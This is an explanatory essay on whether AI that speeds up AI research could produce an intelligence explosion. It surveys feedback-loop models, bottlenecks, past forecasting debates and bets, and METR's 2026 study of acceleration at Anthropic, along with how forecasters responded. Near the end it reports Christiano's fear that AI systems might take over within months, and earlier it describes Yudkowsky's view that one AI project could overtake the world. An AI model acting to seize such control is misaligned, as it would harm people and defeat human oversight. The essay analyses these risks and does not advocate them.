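One weakness is that Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and company headcounts have grown two- to threefold. When two inputs grow together, it is impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed to progress. This matters because after automation the AI workforce could grow much faster than the number of chips available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to separate the effects of the two inputs, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

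### How strong the loop is now

Today's AI systems do only part of the research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. To measure the effect, Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a loop of arrows, in which better software raises capability, capability raises research effort, and effort improves the software. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop, and adjusting for how past discoveries make new ones harder or easier, gives the loop's strength. If the strength is above 1, progress accelerates even without more human staff or chips. In the simplest model, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the loop's strength is r.

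Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the computing power used to train a model has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same. With r = 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points, or grow by roughly 15% per point.

They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

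Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also mention METR's survey of technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Those workers weren't all AI researchers, but their answers show how much the result depends on this one number:

| Speed-up over 16 index points | Extra research effort when efficiency doubles | How much stronger the loop must become |
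|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 48% | 1.8 times |
| 2-fold | 22% | 3.6 times |
| 1.4-fold | 10% | 7.3 times |

Naam estimates the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures its strength in the same way, that corresponds to a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points. His disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues may therefore be mostly about how much AI helps researchers. He notes that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks at Anthropic, but the company's chart shows none that AI completed autonomously. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

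One reply is that the loop is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period that began when coding agents were barely useful, and the latest index point may be worth more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns have been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. METR guesses that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, and Noah Smith sets this guess against Naam's case in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. If correct, the guess would also point to a stronger loop, but it relies on data that the public can't check.

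Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. Patel estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. This is a good argument for a fast start, but a one-off increase in the workforce doesn't change r, so it can't show that progress would keep accelerating.

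The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam. According to Smith's summary, they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Extra AI workers may also add less than extra people. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel gets through a list of problems faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. The record of human research already includes the waste from adding people to a project, so this matters only if adding copies of an AI is more wasteful. If doubling the number of copies helped only as much as hiring 41% more people, each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate only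 if r were above 2.

### Chips, training time and data

Experiments probably slow the loop more than anything else. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share that goes to running AI workers shows how much a small increase in AI labour would help. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures implying that one index point has the same effect as having 16% to 35% more AI workers. With r = 1 and the higher figure, the loop would sustain itself only if AI workers took up at least 51% of all research spending. With the lower figure, they would have to take up slightly more than 100%, so the loop could not sustain itself. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments in 2024.

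Forethought considers two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware: the limited number of experiments the chips can run at once, and the months it takes to train each new model. It argues that better software can ease both, since more efficient algorithms let each experiment and training run use less computation. However, Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones, which could limit the gains on fixed hardware. In the extreme case, a better algorithm does nothing until the company has enough chips to exploit it, so progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually stops.

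AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training. If AI made one infinitely efficient but couldn't improve the other, training would become only twice as efficient. Code that runs its chips at 50% of their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part holding it back.

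Training time limits the shape of an explosion as well as its speed. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop, rapidly approaches zero. In the simplest model with r = 2, progress reaches infinity after 20.5 months. If the AI workforce instead improves only when a new model arrives every three months, efficiency rises 28-fold after 21 months and about 9,000-fold after 30. This is still faster than exponential growth, but developers would see a finite number of models, three months apart.

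A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write its own training problems in mathematics and programming, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Other subjects lack such a check, so AI may need new methods for learning from far fewer examples. The result could be a narrow takeoff, limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think that self-sustaining progress is more likely in the near term in easily verified skills like programming than in broad ability. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly doubts that large gains in mathematics and coding alone would soon transform the rest of the economy.

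None of these limits is permanent if chips keep improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two slower feedback loops to the software one. In the first, AI also designs better chips, and in the second, it also helps to build more of them. Forethought considers the loop that combines software with chip design more likely than not to accelerate, and the loop that combines all three very likely to accelerate eventually, after longer delays. A forecast of slow long-run progress could therefore be wrong even if the software loop alone fizzles out.

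### Models in which the conditions change

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a takeoff model that separates coding from research taste. The model first extends METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading company. Automated coding then speeds up research, but only up to a point, because the company has a limited number of chips to run the code on. Further acceleration depends on AI choosing better experiments, so that the company learns more from each one. Progress can keep speeding up on the same chips if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. The model measures takeoff as the time between milestones. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions two of them in *Quickly, There's No Time*: an AI that can fully automate AI research, and one that can do all digital tasks.

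This structure gives forecasters more to measure than a single r. But for the later stages, they need to know how much better an AI's taste can become than the best human researcher's and how much that would help, and nobody has observed either.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets the strength of the loop change as AI improves. His model has a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for an infectious disease:

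R = χ × a ÷ σ

- a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research.
- χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment.
- σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

If R is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, while if R is below 1, the improvements shrink with each cycle. Adding money or researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so a company can advance quickly even when its R is low. R may also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

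Burtsev ran the model with several values of a. He put present capability at 0, the limit of the current approach at 1, human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He set the speed so that, without feedback, human-level AI would arrive in 2050, close to the median in a recent survey of experts.

| a | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
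| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev stresses that these are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ. The table still shows how much the gap between the two milestones depends on feedback. Raising a from 3 to 15 brings human-level AI forward by about eight years but shortens the gap from almost twelve years to less than six months. Even with a = 0.5, where R never exceeds 1, superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than with no feedback.

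The limit of 1 applies only to the current approach, and a discovery can change it. Suppose a = 3 when AI reaches human level. R is then about 0.75, so improvements are dying away. If somebody invents a new architecture that raises the limit from 1 to 1.5, further progress immediately gets easier and R jumps to about 1.5. An invention that isn't in the model has then turned a process that was dying away into an explosion, with no change in the AI itself.

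Sharing ideas can have the same effect. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each company's improvements also contribute 0.4 to the other's research. Together they have an R of 1.1, so progress accelerates, although neither company could sustain it alone. Someone who measured only one company's loop would miss this.

### Whether past curves carry over

Like the trend lines for test scores, these models rely on the record of human research, which shows what happens when more people work on a problem but not when their minds get better. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report for MIRI, Yudkowsky questioned whether such records carry over to AI. He noted that technological trends such as the steady improvement of computer chips came from researchers whose brains stayed much the same. If the researchers had been running on the chips and had thought faster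 with every generation, there would be no reason to expect the same trend.

Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about better minds. Our ancestors' brains grew over a few million years, and the results included language and science, which don't look like the products of steeply diminishing returns. This is reasonable evidence that improving a mind can produce enormous gains. But it is a single case, and much of what humans achieved came from passing on knowledge for thousands of years after the species' brains had stopped getting larger. We also can't infer much from it about the value of r for neural networks.

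The objection applies to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort, and assume all three act on existing knowledge in the same way. This lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. They acknowledge that the returns to intelligence and the differences between humans and AI are poorly understood, and they don't expect the historical ratio to hold if self-improvement pushes progress off its steady path.

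Economists argue that the record is still useful because r, like the trend in the capability index, already averages over inventions that nobody foresaw. Researchers have also found that steady progress takes more and more effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. A forecaster who expects the same of AI research is relying on a pattern that has held through many changes of technology.

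A forecast of total progress can be more accurate than forecasts of the individual inventions, because errors in the individual forecasts mostly cancel when there are many of them. Suppose a year's progress comes from 100 independent improvements of similar expected size, and each typically differs from its expected size by 100%. The year's total will typically be off by only 10%. If the progress came from four big breakthroughs instead, the total would typically be off by 50%.

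But the errors cancel only if they are independent. A successor with much better judgement would raise every experiment's chance of success at once, and one that had run out of checkable problems would lower it. When one cause shifts all 100 results, averaging them doesn't reduce the shift. So the economists are right that not knowing the next hundred ideas does little harm to a forecast, but Yudkowsky is also right that a change in whoever finds those ideas could make the forecast much less accurate.

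### Why the uncertainty runs both ways

The successors' discoveries could push r up or down. A method for learning from far fewer examples might open up many new ideas, and a good method for predicting the results of experiments would get more progress out of the same chips. But AI researchers might also use up the easy improvements within months, or switch to a kind of AI that is harder to improve. Forethought cites a study of algorithms in general, most of them outside AI, which found that close to half of the types had seen essentially no gain in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled theirs in less than a year on average. A forecaster who knows only that a successor will use an unfamiliar algorithm can say little about which group that algorithm will belong to.

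Even a late change in r makes a noticeable difference. Suppose that efficiency doubles five times with r = 1.2, which takes about 24 months if the first doubling takes six. The sixth doubling would then take 3.4 months. If r stays at 1.2, each later doubling is 11% shorter than the last, and doublings six through ten take about 14 months in total. If a discovery raises r to 2, each is 29% shorter and the five take 9 months. If new ideas become much harder to find and r falls to 0.8, each is 19% longer and the five take 24 months. The three cases are identical for the first two years, so a forecaster could not have told them apart from the trend.

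Not knowing what a smarter machine will invent should make a forecaster less confident about whether progress will accelerate. People sometimes argue that it means takeoff will probably be fast, but that conclusion needs a further reason to expect r to rise, such as Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for r is 0.8, with errors that follow a bell curve and a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that r exceeds 1, which would mean accelerating progress, is then about 2%. If the forecaster widens the standard deviation to 0.4 because future discoveries could change r a lot, the chance rises to 31%. For a second forecaster, whose best guess is 1.2, the same change lowers the chance from 98% to 69%.

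The first forecaster now has much more reason to prepare for a fast takeoff, because a 31% chance is large enough to matter. The second has more reason to plan for a slow takeoff as well.

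## How forecasts of AI-driven acceleration have turned out

Two forecasters who disagree about the returns to research can go years without seeing evidence that would settle the question. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson expected slower growth, spread across many projects that borrowed from each other.

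### Testing a distant claim on nearby cases

In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a December 2008 post, Hanson complained that it is much too easy to invent new theories. He wanted people to test a theory on well-understood cases before applying it to the far future. For example, astronomers who explain the huge voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter should first look for some of that matter nearby.

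Hanson had already tried to test Yudkowsky's theory. According to that theory, the biggest accelerations come when something changes the process that makes the improvements, as sexual reproduction changed natural selection. Hanson inferred that the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with writing and science. He thought the historical record fitted this poorly. Growth had sped up by similar factors with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, while the theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans brought by far the largest jump of the three.

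Yudkowsky replied in *Observing Optimization* that he approved of the attempt but hadn't thought to derive such predictions. He also questioned what a growth rate of "capability" would measure, noting that even the modest claim that sex speeds up evolution is hard to test because biologists disagree about what to count. His point about measurement was fair, but past cases can't give a theory much support if none of them can count against it.

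In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in a few days and surpassed every earlier version of the program. Yudkowsky and Hanson then returned to their dispute, each interpreting the result after the fact. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for fast takeoff because the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one game is little evidence about systems that must do many different things.

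Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, tried to get predictions on the record when he debated Yudkowsky in late 2021. He offered odds on near-term AI capabilities and pressed for events on which their views differed, but they found few. Yudkowsky thought trends could run smoothly for years before a break, and his view didn't include a date for it.

Smooth progress is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Suppose a trend has a 95% chance of holding for another year on the gradual view and an 85% chance on Yudkowsky's. Each year the trend holds would then multiply the odds in favour of the gradual view by only 1.12. It would take about ten such years to triple the odds, and an intelligence explosion might come sooner.

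### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement that they could settle by 2025. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six very hard problems. Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% that this would happen by the 2025 contest. Christiano put it below 8%, and put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem below 4%. He published the terms in February 2022.

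In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI relied on former medallists. Yudkowsky therefore won his bet with Christiano. Both models failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rules, so Christiano's other forecast held up.

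Yudkowsky gave gold at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should at least double the odds of whatever view produced his forecast, relative to Christiano's. Without a gold medal, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10% (0.92 divided by 0.84). The result is useful evidence, but both men had bet against a gold medal. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked larger groups about a gold medal by 2025. Its superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, gave an average probability of 2.3%, and its experts gave 8.6%.

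The bet also had little to do with recursive self-improvement. People built both models, and an AI can get much better at mathematics without speeding up the research that produces its successor. Someone who believed in a gradual takeoff could still have expected a gold medal in 2025.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that by early 2026 AI would help the leading company make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. It also predicted that the company would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

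Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with events through the end of 2025. Most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantities it predicted were advancing at about 65% of the forecast pace. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging all the predictions individually gave 75%. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their overall grade to about 75%.

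At 65% of the forecast pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated. They expected further delays because companies couldn't keep adding staff and computing power as fast as before, though that expectation left out any help from AI.

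Their other forecasts moved in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, predicted when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had performed well on METR's tests, and he now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. They were somewhat more confident because they had added new methods, such as extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers.

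Other specialists expected little acceleration in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Redwood's post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* said research engineering might go about twice as fast by early 2027, but gave only about a 6% chance that AI as powerful as Anthropic was predicting would exist by then.

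These numbers measure different things. Engineering is only one part of research, and progress also comes from training each model with more computing power than the last. If half of all progress comes from extra computing power, which AI doesn't affect, and research output grows with the square root of labour, then making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would take 2.4 times as much research output, and so nearly six times as much labour.

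Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate how much coding agents had raised a researcher's total output. Assuming that each line was as valuable as before, he found that output had more than doubled under every economic model he tried. This was a strong claim in July 2026, and he noted that colleagues at METR disagreed. The estimate also doesn't show how doubling a researcher's output affects the pace of progress.

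### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It published its report on 5 November, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints much of the text in German. The main result is an acceleration factor, the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period.

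Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers did the work over 11 weeks. Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of how much its algorithms had improved, and its own forecasts of how a future model would score. The researchers also held about 15 interviews with important staff. Two Anthropic employees who specialised in measuring acceleration met with them often and helped with the analysis.

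The most precise result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, the scores of the company's best models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

After considering doubts the interval doesn't cover, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project had come to this view, but they still disagreed among themselves. They had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends so heavily on adding computing power.

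An acceleration factor of two could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that one obvious candidate, faster growth in the company's training computing power, had not begun. It guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration came from AI, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. With the same share, AI's factor would be only 1.24 if the true overall factor is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

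Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. Those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick polls on the company's chat system and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

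People were still in charge of the research. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, which would matter most for whether the acceleration continues. It saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view had changed several times as it learned more. Even if the conclusion is right, progress could continue without the loop getting stronger.

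### What the public cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which findings depended on missing evidence, but METR admitted that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should for a question this important. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

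Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he confirmed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said the size of the effect was hard to determine. He defended the redactions, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood relative to its safety policy.

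There is also some reason to worry about METR's independence. It doesn't take money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside. But METR has criticised Anthropic before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had read too much into a small staff survey.

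The choice of tasks may exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If the company's models improved twice as fast at these tasks but no faster at vague, open-ended work, the index would still show a factor of about two. But METR saw cases in which the index had risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so the index could also understate the acceleration.

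The estimated acceleration depends just as much on the baseline. Suppose an index now rises by 26 points a year. If it rose by 13.7 points a year earlier, the acceleration factor is 1.9. But if that earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 18 points a year, the factor relative to the normal rate is only 1.4. METR gives reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds an acceleration in Anthropic's public results, but attributes much of it to the company starting behind its competitors and catching up.

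### Why released models show less

Epoch AI's index of publicly available models showed no comparable change up to September 2026. However, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's report, scored well above the trend. OpenAI also found little acceleration with its own version of the index. It measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. The two figures cover different models and periods.

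Part of the gap comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported an estimated acceleration factor of about 1.7 in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The increase is too small to explain the whole difference from Epoch's line. But if a company waits longer to release its models, public scores will understate its progress even if every score is accurate.

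The tests also differ. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't find a clear explanation, but his best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's, which would favour Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares specialised versions of its index and finds that Claude models usually score higher on programming than their general scores would predict. Todd pays more attention to Anthropic's index because programming agents matter more for starting a feedback loop, but the focus on programming may also make its rise weaker evidence about AI in general.

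One company can also accelerate without speeding up the frontier, which is set by the best model from any company. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and a competitor 10 points behind starts gaining 26. The competitor catches up after ten months. Until then, the best score still rises 14 points a year, so an index of the best models would not show the acceleration.

AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up that seemed to come from reasoning models, which people had invented. Knowing that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration requires the kind of non-public evidence METR saw about staff, experiments and computing power.

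Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than METR's conclusion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, it still said it saw no sustained doubling. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The November estimate of 1.9 has wide error bars, so the true factor could be two or something lower, and the estimate doesn't strictly contradict the September statement.

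### How forecasters responded

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts. It focused on when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning roughly AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it entirely than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. In the update, every forecaster in the group expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

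Their own model had not predicted the acceleration. They estimated that AI accounted for a factor of 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive they had, gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November 2026. On this measure, the real world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the same group had said progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

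Both statements can be true, because the earlier grade compared a range of quantities with the scenario, while the new estimate compares only how much AI speeds up research at one company. Overall progress can be behind the scenario even if AI is speeding up that company's research more than the scenario predicted. But the two results show how hard it is to give *AI 2027* a single grade, even for the people who wrote it.

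The group then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
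| Keep only runs of their model that match a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several rely on figures from Anthropic, including the automation index described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures the share of research that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Extending such a short series by another year is risky, and an error in Anthropic's data would shift several of the predicted dates together.

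The method behind the last row of the table can easily mislead. A growth model produces thousands of possible futures, each with different assumptions about how hard research is and how much AI helps. The forecasters kept only the futures in which AI's effect was close to 1.7 in November 2026, then looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived. In these futures, AI tended to have unusually good judgement already, so it took over the research soon afterwards. When the forecasters also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because futures that fitted both numbers usually had slower growth than those that fitted only the November one.

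Filtering assumes the model is right and only its settings were in doubt. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the model and METR's estimate are both right, and that a number this high has a 4% chance of appearing if they are and a 50% chance if either is wrong. Seeing the number then raises the probability that something is wrong from 10% to 58%. These probabilities are invented, apart from the 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

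Christiano's change was more surprising, given his history. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano gave three days of talks after METR's report, predicted very rapid progress soon, and thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security had improved a lot. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. He is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

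Christiano now expects takeoff sooner and with less time between its stages, but this doesn't mean Yudkowsky has won their old argument. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that AI would be moderately good at speeding up research before it became extremely good at it. If Anthropic's progress doubled while people were still choosing the experiments, that is roughly what he described, though a gradual takeoff can also be dangerously fast.

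Mowshowitz didn't move as far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought some people were treating superintelligence that year as expected when it was only possible. He also saw little reason for surprise, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But she also said the debate most urgently needed much more concrete evidence.

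### Real tasks and the case against a runaway

Naam responded to the alarm with data from work that employees had given to AI. He estimates that, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks that take about nine. Forecasters who extrapolate METR's task lengths from capability scores get lengths 33 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. Both gaps are larger than the one METR had expected between general programmers and experts who know the code, which was up to tenfold. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

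OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, supplied the newer figures. The same data look better for AI at a lower standard of success. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. People willing to check the work and discard the failures can therefore see a large change even if those who need reliable help see little.

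Researchers may prefer the second way of working, because a failed attempt takes little of their own time. Suppose an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks that would take a person six hours, and checking each result takes half an hour. A researcher who delegates ten such tasks spends five hours checking and gets 3.5 finished tasks, which would have taken 21 hours by hand. The calculation fails if errors are hard to spot. It also assumes that the research has plenty of independent tasks.

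OpenAI's staff seem to find AI agents worthwhile. By October, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 research employees, the median respondent said they would rather give up 40% of their team's people for three months, or 30% of its computing power, than lose the best coding agents. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but these make it harder to believe that the agents are useless.

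Researchers can use AI agents heavily and still see only modest acceleration, because if one step of a project still needs people, speeding up the others helps less and less. The agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write software that runs finished models. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rise in success could look too large if researchers learned to avoid tasks the agents would fail, or too small if they began delegating harder ones.

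Naam's data therefore count against the benchmark forecasts if they are read literally, as predicting that AI would soon do months of research unsupervised. The data count less against METR's estimate, because METR found that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, and AI could help a team finish a month-long project in half the time even if it couldn't complete the project alone.

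Work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offers a better objection. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training computing power doesn't rule this out, because companies also spend on people, experiments and training data. If money explains most of the acceleration, progress should slow when spending does, whereas if AI explains most of it, progress could keep accelerating on the same budget. Finding out which is right would require the internal figures that Anthropic removed. After OpenAI's November report, Naam criticised Anthropic for not publishing anything as detailed.

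### A surprise about pace is not a surprise about designs

The forecasts of acceleration were specific enough to be proved wrong. Greenblatt's range for 2026 ended at 1.3, which was also the bottom of the range that METR considered unsurprising. The AI Futures model's low probability was for an event defined by a specific number and date. Neither forecast required predicting what Anthropic would invent, and the surprise came from the total effect of its inventions. Even someone who had known the next model's architecture might have made the same mistake, because the acceleration depended on how researchers used hundreds of small contributions from AI.

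A forecast of exactly 1.9 would have been evidence that the forecaster had a good method of estimating pace, or was lucky. It still wouldn't have shown that they could name a single successful experiment in advance. The redactions make that ability harder to test even in hindsight, because outsiders can't compare an old list of expected breakthroughs with the causes Anthropic kept secret.

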